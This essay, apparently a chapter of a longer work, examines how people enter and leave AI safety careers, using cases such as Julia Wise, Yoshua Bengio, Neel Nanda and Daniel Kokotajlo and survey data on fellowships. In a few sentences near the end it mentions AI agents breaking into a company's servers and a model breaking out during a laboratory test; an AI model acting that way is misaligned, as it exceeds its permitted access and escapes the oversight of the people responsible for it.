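In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Julia Wise (2022) describes reading about the danger from AI in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about it. She could see how badly things might go, but she was committed to global health and did not want another cause competing with it. She also didn't understand what the one institute asking for donations was doing, and the people involved seemed to be "California tech guys". Then in 2017 a friend and colleague became very worried about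 AI. The friend had worked at an early version of that institute, but she was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, and she "felt like My People". Her worry "clicked" with Wise, who began to feel the danger viscerally.

So far, Wise's story resembles those of the converts whom Lofland and Stark watched adopt their friends' opinions. But she doesn't report feeling that she had only one option. She looked again at what people were doing about AI and found policy projects she could understand. She became more willing to donate to such work and started encouraging others to consider it. She kept her job, which already served several causes, and went on giving to global health. So although her belief changed fairly abruptly, she never opted, converted or drifted into AI safety work.

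A reader objected that Wise's story contradicts its moral. Wise meant to warn that a subculture's style is little evidence of whether it is right, yet she had started to listen only when the worry came from someone like herself. Wise agreed. She thought people do choose which arguments to look into for arbitrary reasons, and wished she had had a better way to choose. Her friend's alarm prompted her to look, like one of Fisch's triggers, so it doesn't count against what she found.

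Apart from her friend's influence, Wise mentions that after she had children, she felt in her gut that it was extremely important for them to have long and healthy lives. If her values changed during these years, parenthood may have changed them more than anything she learned about AI did.

People whose friends worry about AI do not always come to share the worry. A Finnish data scientist joined, and later helped organise, a local group for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Several of her friends there were worried about AI. She put off forming a view for years, partly by telling herself that she didn't know enough. In 2021 she finally finished *Superintelligence*, and afterwards took the risk less seriously. She preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and then took a course on AI safety. In 2022 she wrote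 that she still had no coherent opinion and still couldn't see why others were convinced.

She did learn to sound convinced. In discussions she used the field's jargon and talked about what "we" should work on, and after course meetings she felt relieved, as though she had got away with something. Snow and Machalek's proposal to identify converts by how they talk would have misclassified her. Studies of people who entered the field also miss cases like hers, in which the friends, books and course that entrants usually credit weren't enough.

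When she asked her friends what had persuaded them, most said they had started reading about the subject because they had always thought it important. If they were right, they never converted, and taking a job in the field would be an ordinary decision for them. But people who have forgotten that they ever thought otherwise also say this.

### Bengio's change of direction

Yoshua Bengio's move into AI safety was a much bigger change. He shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for work that helped to make modern AI possible, and he now works on making AI safe. He has explained the change repeatedly since 2023, so we can compare his earlier and later accounts.

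Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, wrote in 2023 that he had read a draft of Russell's book in 2019. He understood its arguments "intellectually" but had not taken in what they meant for his own career, and he carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now believed with 90 per cent confidence that it would take 5 to 20 years. His concern "gradually grew" through the winter and spring, and he decided to sign a public letter asking for more caution. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports a "visceral" first reaction to ChatGPT, followed by months of adjustment, so he may have become alarmed quickly, even though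 he took months to accept it.

His later descriptions are more dramatic, and they suggest different kinds of decision. The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network* quotes him as writing, two years after the change, that he felt he "had no other choice" than to devote the rest of his career to reducing the risks, which is how a convert talks. But *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which he said that "deciding I would do something about it" had saved him from anxiety, as someone who opts might say. Fortune (2026) adds that he remembers feeling "desperate" in 2023, with no idea how anyone could fix the problem.

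These statements can all be true. Perhaps Bengio felt that he had to help and then had to decide how. He could have campaigned, retired, or gone back to his old research with a bad conscience. Instead, he took up a new line of research in 2023, and *Introducing LawZero* presents the non-profit he later founded as the result of that research.

It is less clear that his values changed. In 2023 he described asking whether his work was still aligned with his values, which suggests that he had kept them. He wanted AI to benefit humanity both before and after ChatGPT. He has said that his motive is love for his children, and for all children, and he presumably loved his own before then. On Frankfurt's view, an old love and a new belief about what threatens the people one loves are enough to produce a "must". He now considers it "wrong and short-sighted" to have ignored the harm that his science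 could do, but he doesn't regard his decades of research as wicked.

His beliefs did change deeply, including what he looked for and counted as evidence, and Ullmann-Margalit placed opting at that level. I would code the change of belief as gradual and the change of work as possibly converting. The best evidence for converting is his phrase about having no other choice, but he wrote it after he had already worked on the problem for two years.

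### Experienced people who try to get in

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety work, and to seven people who lead organisations in the field or help them find staff. The professionals had worked for an average of about 15 years in areas such as law, government, health care and technology. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. At least three had given up secure, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. One candidate went through eight selection stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single job.

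People who put in this much effort know they are trying to change careers, so they aren't drifting as the engineer did. But the interviewers had looked for people making deliberate and substantial efforts, and found most of them through an earlier article on the same subject. They would have missed someone whose employer moved her to a safety team, or someone who spent a few weekends working on a friend's software and stayed. Drifters like these had almost no chance of being included, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how many there are.

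The interviews also don't show that these professionals were opting. Giving up a secure job is a sacrifice, but it doesn't have to change what a person cares about. The interviewees mentioned fear of catastrophe, a wish to use their experience, and a sense of responsibility that having children had strengthened. They already had these motives when they started applying. Nothing in the interviews suggests that they expected their values to change.

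Emily Marais (2026) wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* while she was still trying to make the move, so her account is less exposed to hindsight. She was a freelance web designer and worried about what AI was doing to her trade. In late 2025 a website recommended her a video about a scenario in which AI ends in disaster, and she was "immediately gripped". She read more and took an introductory course on effective altruism, and by the end of it she was sure she wanted to work on AI safety. She then redesigned parts of two organisations' websites without pay. For six months she treated her paid work "like a side project", though she kept her commercial clients. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract.

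The video might have begun a conversion, but she describes taking a course and reading more before she made up her mind, and she doesn't say that web design became impossible for her. She hasn't drifted either, because she knows where she is trying to go. She still has her clients, so she could turn back. Her steps look like the small-step strategy, except that she is using them to find out whether anyone will pay her for the work, not whether she wants it. Several of the professionals in the interviews seem to be in the same position, moving in small steps because employers won't let them take a large one.

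A product manager in London finance came closer to a planned decision. He had donated to global health charities since about 2015, and he began reading about AI safety after the pandemic drew him into discussions of other large risks. He had two young daughters, and he and his wife agreed beforehand on the least the family could live on. He also ruled out short-term and grant-funded posts. He spent about 18 months taking courses and applying for jobs, and ten of his applications did not lead to an interview. He then took a job with a research fellowship at a substantial pay cut. He clearly believed that he had a choice, but afterwards he said it was freeing to know that he could change course, which suggests that he did not see the move as irreversible.

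Milos Borenovic may be a better example of opting. According to the notes to BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he decided to step down as a chief executive to devote himself to AI safety. A chief executive who steps down usually can't get the job back a year later. But BlueDot runs the courses he entered the field through, so it has an interest in presenting his story favourably. Its notes also leave out whether he expected to change as a person.

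Employers also give applicants a reason to tell their stories in a certain way. People at a conference advised Marais to make her "alignment" visible, meaning something like commitment to the field's concerns. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions about applicants' values that in practice tested how well applicants knew the community, including which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. An applicant who says that she has thought hard about the risks, or that she can no longer ignore them, will do better than one who says that she started by helping a friend and gradually became involved, so drifters have another reason to change their stories.

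### Friends, books and invitations

Younger entrants usually have no career to give up, and they often start with a student group. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on global catastrophic risks, and asked them to name the four things that had influenced their careers most. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, came next with 11 per cent. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding.

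*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns against taking these figures at face value. Some respondents came from the organisations whose influence was being assessed, and all respondents knew who was asking. The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 52 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men named personal contacts as important, but the survey asked about joining the movement, not about working on AI.

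Even a complete and accurate list of what influenced someone would not show whether she opted, converted or drifted. A friend can give her reasons to weigh, persuade her that there is nothing to weigh, or invite her to one thing after another. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance, thinks her friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner than she otherwise would have. She could truthfully list them among her main influences even if she would have entered the field without them.

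The fuller stories are more useful because they give the order of events. Max Nadeau already believed at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it mattered how it went, though he wasn't teaching himself anything in particular about AI safety.

 

He did not know that anyone was working on the problem. In college he met people who were, and one of them got him invited to a California workshop that he calls "extremely random". Someone there offered him a teaching post at a machine learning training camp. He expected to stay in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The post led to an internship, for which he took a semester off, and someone he met during the internship later offered him a job.

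This looks like drifting from outside, but it may not be drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, which requires small steps to lead a person to a new set of values as well as a job. His steps led him to a job, but he had cared about the outcome since school, so his values may not have changed.

Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, fits the description better. As a teenager he searched for the most effective charities. Later, people he knew at Stanford asked him to help build a student community at MIT, and then he was invited to a workshop on AI risk. He left convinced that he should do something about the risk with his life. Other people had suggested most of the earlier steps, and none of those steps seems to have required him to choose a new life. At the workshop he apparently realised that the decision was a big one, much as the engineer did before she signed. He may have started by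 drifting and ended by opting or converting, depending on whether he thought he could still say no.

Interviews with eleven AI safety researchers in 2022 show more variety in how people enter the field. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017, during a doctorate in AI, and it convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem. He then set out to learn whether he was suited to working on it. He studied mathematics on his own, did an internship, and changed both his subject and his supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar took up machine learning because an article had persuaded him that AI would matter enormously. Only gradually, while attending conferences for his job at IBM, did he begin to worry that researchers were ignoring its long-term effects. Ethan Perez wanted to use his skills in mathematics and computing to do good, and moved towards safety during his doctorate.

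Turner seems to have entered the field deliberately, and Bajgar and Perez gradually. We can't conclude more from the published summaries, which are short and record what people read and where they worked but rarely what they expected to become. The eleven interviewees are also far from typical of everyone who might have entered. All of them knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, most were active in at least one, and all had stayed long enough to be interviewed as AI safety researchers.

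### A course, a fellowship and a job

Many people now enter through a series of programmes, each requiring a little more commitment than the last. BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, lasts twelve weeks. It pays for housing and meals on top of a $15,000 stipend, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. A job may follow. Someone could take these steps while drifting or while testing the work.

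Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, used the small-step strategy knowingly.

As a student he was fairly sure he would go into finance. An adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he was being too perfectionist and should gather information instead of trying to decide what to do for the rest of his life. In 2020 he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but he decided to spend a year on three AI safety internships.

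By Nanda's own account, one of the three placements was "kind of useless" for making a difference and another was a bit of a mess, partly because he was working remotely across an eight-hour time difference. Only the one at DeepMind gave him a clear sense of a career he could learn. He took the two disappointments as evidence about those placements and not about the whole field, which was reasonable, since he had learned from the third that the work could suit him. Someone applying a stricter test might have gone into finance instead. But he also came out of the year with a much stronger feeling that something big was happening and that he could help, so the trial had probably changed him as well as informed him. After he took a job at Anthropic and found that he was very good at one kind of research, he considered the decision to stay in the field more or less settled.

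Most participants don't leave such a clear account, so records from before the programme began are useful. The organisers of an online course on AI alignment had some for their 2022 intake, because applicants had to describe their career plans. They accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. About two years later, they found that 123 did so more or less full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and the other 20 had planned something else or had no plan.

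About four in five of those who entered the field (85 out of 105) already had AI safety work in mind before the course's first session. They may still have drifted into wanting it earlier, and they may not have expected the work to change their values. The other 20 are the most likely to have drifted in, and the organisers think that most of them would not be in the field without the course. But any of them could also have finished the course, seen that they faced a big decision, and made it knowingly. Applicants who want a place have a reason to exaggerate their ambitions, so the 85 may include some people who were merely curious.

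These figures don't show how much the course achieved, because nobody followed a similar group who hadn't taken it. BlueDot Impact now advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't explain on the same page which roles qualify, or how many of them were filled by graduates who were already on their way to such a job.

MATS has trained 446 fellows and reports an even higher figure, with about 80 per cent of alumni now working directly on AI safety or security. In its late 2025 survey, which drew replies from 123 alumni, between 83 and 100 per cent of each recent cohort worked for AI safety organisations, although the survey's written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. When it asked what had helped them, 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV,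 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. These answers help explain how alumni became employable but don't show why they wanted the work.

It is also not always clear which jobs should count. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. One of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". It is hard to infer from an employer's name what someone works on, and harder to infer whether their values have changed.

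A high rate of fellows staying on is compatible with every explanation considered so far. They may have made an ordinary decision before they applied and used the fellowship as training. They may have been testing the work and found they liked it. Or they may have changed during twelve weeks among people who care about little else, and then judged the trial by their new standards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which friends, colleagues, partners and funders often overlap. It quotes a Harvard researcher who compared academics' past suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The comparison describes how outsiders saw the field, and isn't evidence that fellows think less clearly.

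Competition has probably made it rarer for people to drift into AI safety without realising that they are trying to enter a field. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and of some 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, about 120 received offers. Nadeau could get a teaching post by talking to someone at a workshop in 2022. An applicant today usually has to fill in forms, explain her motives and choose mentors, which is hard to do without realising what she is trying to enter, though she may still not notice how much she is changing as she does it.

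A programme could easily find out more by asking people on the application form whether they expect the work to change what they care about, whether they could return to their present path, and what would make them stop. It could keep the answers from whoever selects the fellows, so that applicants are less tempted to try to impress. It could then ask the same people again after two years, including those who had turned down a place.

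### Which mode fits whom

On the present evidence, the answer depends on the group, and for most groups it differs between coming to care and changing work.

| Group | Coming to care about the risk | Changing work | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who met the idea at school or university | Mostly gradual, through reading and friends | Mostly ordinary decisions or trials, with some drifting | Moderate |
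| Experienced professionals applying from outside | Gradual for some, abrupt for others | Deliberate, and occasionally close to opting | Good that it is deliberate, weak that it is opting |
| Senior AI researchers who change direction | Gradual in Bengio's case | Possibly converting | Weak, because it rests on one person |
| People whose employers or friends draw them in | Unknown | Probably drifting, or the combination with no name | Very weak, because nobody has looked for them |

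The case that people enter AI safety through ordinary decisions is strongest for those who worried about AI long before they could do anything about it. Hobbhahn and Nadeau are examples, as are the 85 people who wanted to enter the field before their course began. The case would be weaker if records from their teens showed that they had cared about quite different things. But a sixteen-year-old who reads an alarming book and gradually comes to agree with it usually hasn't decided on a new life, so if her values change, drifting describes the change better than opting does.

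The accounts here contain surprisingly little evidence of opting. Many people knowingly gave up money or security, and some may have expected to change permanently, but none of them says so, perhaps because interviewers didn't ask. There is slightly more evidence of converting, because Bengio and others use the language of conversion, although the field also rewards people for using it.

Drifting is the hardest to judge, because most of the studies found their subjects through application forms, programmes or public appeals, and drifters are the least likely to respond to these. As more banks, hospitals and government departments begin to test the AI systems they use, more people may take up this work because a manager asked them to, without noticing that they had a choice, like the engineer in one version of her story.

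## How people leave AI safety work

Five years after signing her permanent contract, the engineer is tired and has started looking at other jobs. She could stay in the field but move to a rival research group, go back to payment systems still convinced that AI models are dangerous, or keep her current job and gradually stop believing in the danger. An outsider who hears only that she has "left AI safety" can't tell which of these happened.

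Changing employers is often an ordinary decision. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. He wrote that this was "more easily reversible" than starting a non-profit or becoming an academic. He could leave Anthropic after two months if it turned out to be terrible, but leaving either of the alternatives before two or three years would waste donors' money or other people's time. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) mentions that Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff but stayed in the field, moving to OpenAI to head its work on preparing for severe risks.

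People can also do AI safety work without feeling much alarm. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who worked for an AI safety organisation and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 15 per cent, but "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". Until the events of 2026, the idea that a model might decide to break out during a laboratory test seemed ridiculous to them. Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is very high by ordinary standards, so the writer already had a reason to do the work. If the writer had resigned in the spring of 2026, friends might have described it as a loss of faith, although that faith had never been very strong.

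### Departures that someone else decided

Ullmann-Margalit excluded turning points that people do not choose, so being fired is not opting, converting or drifting. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its policies on sensitive information. The three accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

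The two sides have not published enough for anyone outside the company to settle this dispute. A researcher who knowingly risked her job by sharing something would have made a decision, even if her employer made the final one. But Korbak said talking to METR was his job, which suggests he did not think he was taking such a risk.

Departures that follow a reorganisation are harder to classify. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI closed: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026. After AGI Readiness closed, a policy researcher who had spent almost three and a half years at the company told colleagues that she could now pursue its mission of safe AI more effectively from outside. She chose to leave, but only after OpenAI had closed the team, so her resignation doesn't show that she would have left if the team had stayed open.

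### Resigning in public

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, was prepared to give up more than most people who resign. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, reported in 2024 that OpenAI asked leavers to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. TIME puts his equity at about $2 million, and he wrote at the time that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

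When readers asked him about the sacrifice, he said he didn't know whether it was worth it. He wanted to be free to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. These remarks are useful because he made them so soon after the decision. They suggest that he wasn't a convert, since a convert sees only one course open to her and would be unlikely to wonder whether it was worth the sacrifice.

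Kokotajlo clearly believed that he had a choice, but it is doubtful that he was opting. He had joined OpenAI hoping that it would behave more responsibly as its systems became more powerful, and he "gradually lost trust" that it would. He apparently still wanted the same thing from the company when his opinion of it changed. The loss of his equity also turned out not to be final. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that in May 2024 OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. But like someone who defected from the Eastern bloc in 1985, he had good reason to think the loss permanent when he accepted it. He went on to forecast the development of AI and to campaign for employees' right to warn the public about it.

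Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned the same spring. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *The Breaking Point* (2025), he announced less than two weeks later that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". He may have felt that he could not stay at OpenAI, but he left to continue the same work. His values seem to explain the resignation, and nothing suggests that they changed.

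Steven Adler, another safety researcher at OpenAI, was less confident that a change of employer would help. In posts quoted by Fortune (2025), he argued that competitors willing to cut corners would put pressure on even a laboratory that wanted to be careful. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and wondered whether humanity would last until his retirement. He also said he would miss many parts of his time at the company, so he did not condemn his old life as converts typically do. The posts don't show whether he had seriously considered staying. He has since written about AI safety independently.

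The best candidate for a big decision to leave is the departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic. His resignation letter of February 2026, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, says that after much reflection "what I must do becomes clear". He had no next job, but hoped to study poetry and do more writing, coaching and community work. He left his employer, and perhaps the field, while still believing that the world was in peril, and not only from AI.

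His "must" sounds like converting, but in the letter he was also proud of his work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and thanked his colleagues for their kindness. In a note he quoted a Mary Oliver poem about the day "you finally knew what you had to do", and recalled reading it to colleagues at a retreat in August 2024. He had therefore admired this way of describing a decision for about a year and a half before he resigned, so his "must" is weaker evidence that he felt he had no alternative.

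It is also unclear how much he had changed. The letter ends with a poem about holding on to a thread that stays the same while everything else changes, so he probably saw his values as continuous. Yet he wanted to give "poetic truth" equal standing with scientific truth, which is the sort of change in what counts as evidence that Ullmann-Margalit meant. He credits the idea partly to a Buddhist teacher and may have held it for years. Under the coding rule, he counts as knowing the step was big, but whether he thought he had a choice is coded "unknown".

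Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these, but he may not have been leaving AI safety work. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe him as a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and neither says he worked on safety. If he was helping to build more powerful models, he left AI development because of the danger, and his warnings may be the start of a career in AI safety. He told Axios that he quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps.

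### Losing the belief

Accounts from people who explain why they stopped worrying about AI risk are better evidence of counter-conversions than letters from people who resign in protest, because those who resign in protest usually believe in the risk more strongly than their employers do.

The blogger behind Deep Dish once found the case for AI doom convincing, then found counterarguments that its defenders seemed not to have taken seriously. The blogger's estimate of the chance of disaster "dropped off a cliff" during a period of explosive progress in AI. Events at the time seemed, if anything, to support the old belief, so the counterarguments were probably what changed the blogger's mind. Hundreds of people replied to the essay explaining the change, and in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* the blogger gave up one part of the case against doom and defended another. Calling the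 original essay a "coming-out post" suggests some fear of how other people would react, but someone who keeps revising the case against a former belief does not sound like a typical convert.

Another former believer credits the physicist David Deutsch with changing their mind. The writer says people who fear AI treat language models as though they had hidden minds, and expect a person to appear if the models grow large enough. The writer accepted Deutsch's view before finding a series of videos that explained it more clearly, so here too an argument came first. But that argument addresses only some of the reasons to worry about AI. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's servers in July 2026, and agents can do this whether or not they have minds.

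A third writer had considered AI safety a suitable career, then decided that psychological biases had made the risk seem larger than it was. People usually express probabilities as percentages, so 1 per cent sounds natural to them and a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point sounds absurd. The writer thought there was a good argument that AI safety work had less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion lives would be worth eight lives on average, but a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance would be worth practically nothing.

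The bias is a reason to distrust a casual estimate of 1 per cent, but it doesn't show how far to lower it. A probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰ is lower than that of winning the British national lottery jackpot six times in a row with one ticket each time. Anyone who gives such a low figure must be almost certain that no mistake in their reasoning could matter, but this writer called the supporting argument very rough.

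Beliefs can also weaken without collapsing. One person lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent, based on what they called "vibes", but still thought AI was probably a very serious issue. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes becoming more hopeful, partly because the field had grown from perhaps 20 full-time researchers in 2018 to several hundred or more. It also describes becoming more worried about people misusing AI, and less sure what a single "probability of doom" meant when so many different outcomes were possible. The engineer could revise her views this much and still think her job worth doing.

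In the accounts that give an order, arguments came before any change of employer, and no single event seems to have been decisive. These accounts are probably unrepresentative, because people who write essays about changing their minds are likely to care about arguments. Someone who moved to a well-paid job in AI development and then found sceptical books more persuasive might also describe the books first. The newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study left the group months before he stopped believing. To rule out the same order here, we would need to know when a writer first expressed doubts and when they first applied for another job.

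None of these accounts clearly describes someone who did paid AI safety work, lost the belief and left for that reason. The third writer had only considered doing such work. People who left for that reason surely exist, but it is hard to tell from public accounts whether they converted or just took another job once the old one no longer seemed worthwhile.

### Fading out

The engineer who drifted into AI safety work might drift out of it in the same way. Suppose her research group loses its grant in December. She takes a six-month contract at a bank to pay the rent and applies for safety jobs in the evenings. After three rejections she applies less often. The bank extends her contract. She stops going to the group's Friday lunches because they make her feel guilty, and then stops reading the papers. Two years later she notices that she no longer thinks much about AI, and that she wants to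 be promoted.

Several conditions that would produce such exits are common. In a 2026 survey of around 80 people who worked on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 68 per cent had difficulty switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents volunteered, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. A survey of people still in such work would also miss anyone who had already left because of burnout. Considering leaving is also the opposite of drifting, since it means thinking about the decision.

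One newcomer at a summer residency in 2026 was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. An organiser who knew the newcomer doubted that overwork alone explained it. Colleagues talked about AI at lunch, and housemates who worked in the field talked about it at home. A programme manager suggested that people find it hard to rest when they think their work might prevent a catastrophe, because there is always another reason to keep working. If so, the beliefs that bring people into the field may also help wear them out. Someone who leaves exhausted may still have the same beliefs and values.

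People can run out of money while they still believe in the work. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes four years of trying to become an independent researcher, with funding for only nine months, between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer then applied for more funding, and called it the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The post urges others to stay in the field, and its writer blames nobody else for what went wrong. The writer had recognised that the attempt was over, so this was not drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Others in the same position may keep intending to apply once more, and never announce that they have left because they never decide to leave.

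People can also drift from safety into general AI development without changing jobs. If the engineer builds software that finds faults in AI models, her employer may ask her to repair the faults, then to make the models more reliable for customers, and eventually more capable. Each request is reasonable, and the early ones may well reduce risk. The three MATS alumni who reported working on capabilities are evidence that such moves happen, but not of how they happen. Critics of the field complain that charitable money has paid to train people who now advance AI at the leading companies. This complaint is about where those people ended up, and some of them may have chosen their jobs carefully rather than drifted into them, or may believe that they can do more good from inside.

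Effective altruists have tried to measure something similar, which they call value drift, meaning a weakening of a person's commitment to doing good, whether or not she notices it. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who helps people start charities, looked back at 38 acquaintances who had been committing a substantial share of their money or effort about five years earlier, and found that many no longer were. An analysis of the movement's surveys, which had a larger sample, compared how many people in successive surveys said they had joined in a given year. It estimated that roughly 60 per cent stayed for four or five years, which would mean losing 10 to 12 per cent a year if the rate were steady.

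These figures are only a loose guide to AI safety work. Savoie's acquaintances may not be typical, and people who stop answering a survey have not necessarily left the movement. People can also drop the label "effective altruist" and keep working in AI safety. Employees have a salary and colleagues that give them more reason to stay than a donor, who can lapse by cancelling a bank transfer. But many newcomers to AI safety live on grants and fellowships that last less than a year, so they may be more likely to leave than the donors were. The estimates give reason to expect that a substantial number of people will leave AI safety within five years, but they don't show how many or why.

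### Why dramatic exits are easier to find

People who leave by letting their applications lapse have no last day, and so no obvious occasion to write a resignation letter. People who formally resign may also say nothing. OpenAI's old exit agreement gave departing employees a large financial reason to keep quiet, and confidentiality rules prevented Sharma from sharing two internal documents about his concerns. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, remarks that others leave quietly and gives an example, though the quietest exits are unlikely to reach a journalist.

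Suppose that 100 people leave AI safety work. Sixty fade out, thirty take other jobs for ordinary reasons, and ten resign in protest. If three of the sixty, three of the thirty and eight of the ten publish accounts of leaving, eight of the fourteen accounts will describe a protest. A reader who generalised from these accounts would think that most people leave in protest, although only ten of the 100 did.

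Some accounts also reach far more readers than others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, Leike's had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter had about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's post therefore received over nine tenths of the three accounts' combined views. Lichtenberg describes what Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's, and it isn't evidence of how most people leave.

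Counts of people leaving AI safety work are scarce and rough. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. The figure came from Kokotajlo, who had left himself, and a later article citing Fortune's report changed it to "more than half". In 2024, someone on a discussion site counted seven safety-minded people who had left OpenAI since the previous autumn. The list included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired, and Leike, who was soon doing similar research elsewhere. Gizmodo compares leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. The comparison may be fair to OpenAI, but turnover among the leaders of one company doesn't show how many people leave the field.

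A better count would start with everyone who entered in a given year, for example through a fellowship, and find out what each was doing five years later. Researchers would have to follow up with people who did not reply, because many of them would be drifters. A project planned for autumn 2026 would interview people in AI safety about their relationships with relatives, old friends and former colleagues, and also interview some of those relatives, friends and colleagues. Interviews like these could be just as useful for studying exits, because a relative may remember when someone stopped mentioning AI at dinner, even if that person does not.

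### Leaving compared with entering

Ordinary decisions seem to be as important in leaving as in entering. Alex Irpan moved into AI safety at Google DeepMind after eight years of robotics, partly because he needed to "mix it up" (Irpan, 2024). Boredom can presumably lead people to leave the field too. The public resignations provide clearer evidence of deliberate choice than most stories of entry do, but few of the people who resigned left the field, and their values mostly seem to have stayed the same. When people's values do change, drifting may well be the most common way they leave. As with entry, nobody has looked for drifters in a way that could confirm this.

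When belief weakens first, leaving poses less of a problem for the theory of rational choice than entering does. The engineer had to decide whether to take the job before she acquired the values it would give her. If she later stops believing that AI is dangerous and then looks for other work, she already has the standards by which she will judge the move, so she can use the umbrella method again. Whether she had good reasons to change her mind is a separate question, and she should examine those reasons especially carefully if her doubts began just after a bank offered to double her salary.

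The engineer also seems to have an advantage she lacked at the start. She has now spent twelve years in banking and five in AI safety, so she no longer has to rely on her two friends for evidence about the work. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. Her position resembles that of Ben-Menahem's disillusioned communists, who could see where their principles had led.

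But Mill's test is less decisive here, because the engineer's experience of the second life has changed how she remembers the first. She enjoyed banking when she wanted seniority. If she goes back without that ambition, she will be trying a third life, in a job that has probably changed too. Exhaustion may also make any job without AI look restful. She would judge better if she took a real holiday and spent a few weeks on a banking project before resigning.

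People who came into the field as students lack even this imperfect comparison. Someone who joined a university group at nineteen, moved in with other members and found a safety job at twenty-two may know no other adult life. She may have entered through a series of ordinary steps, but leaving at thirty could mean giving up her friends, her home and most of what she cares about for a life she can hardly imagine. If she understands this and believes she could also stay, deciding whether to leave may be her first opting situation.
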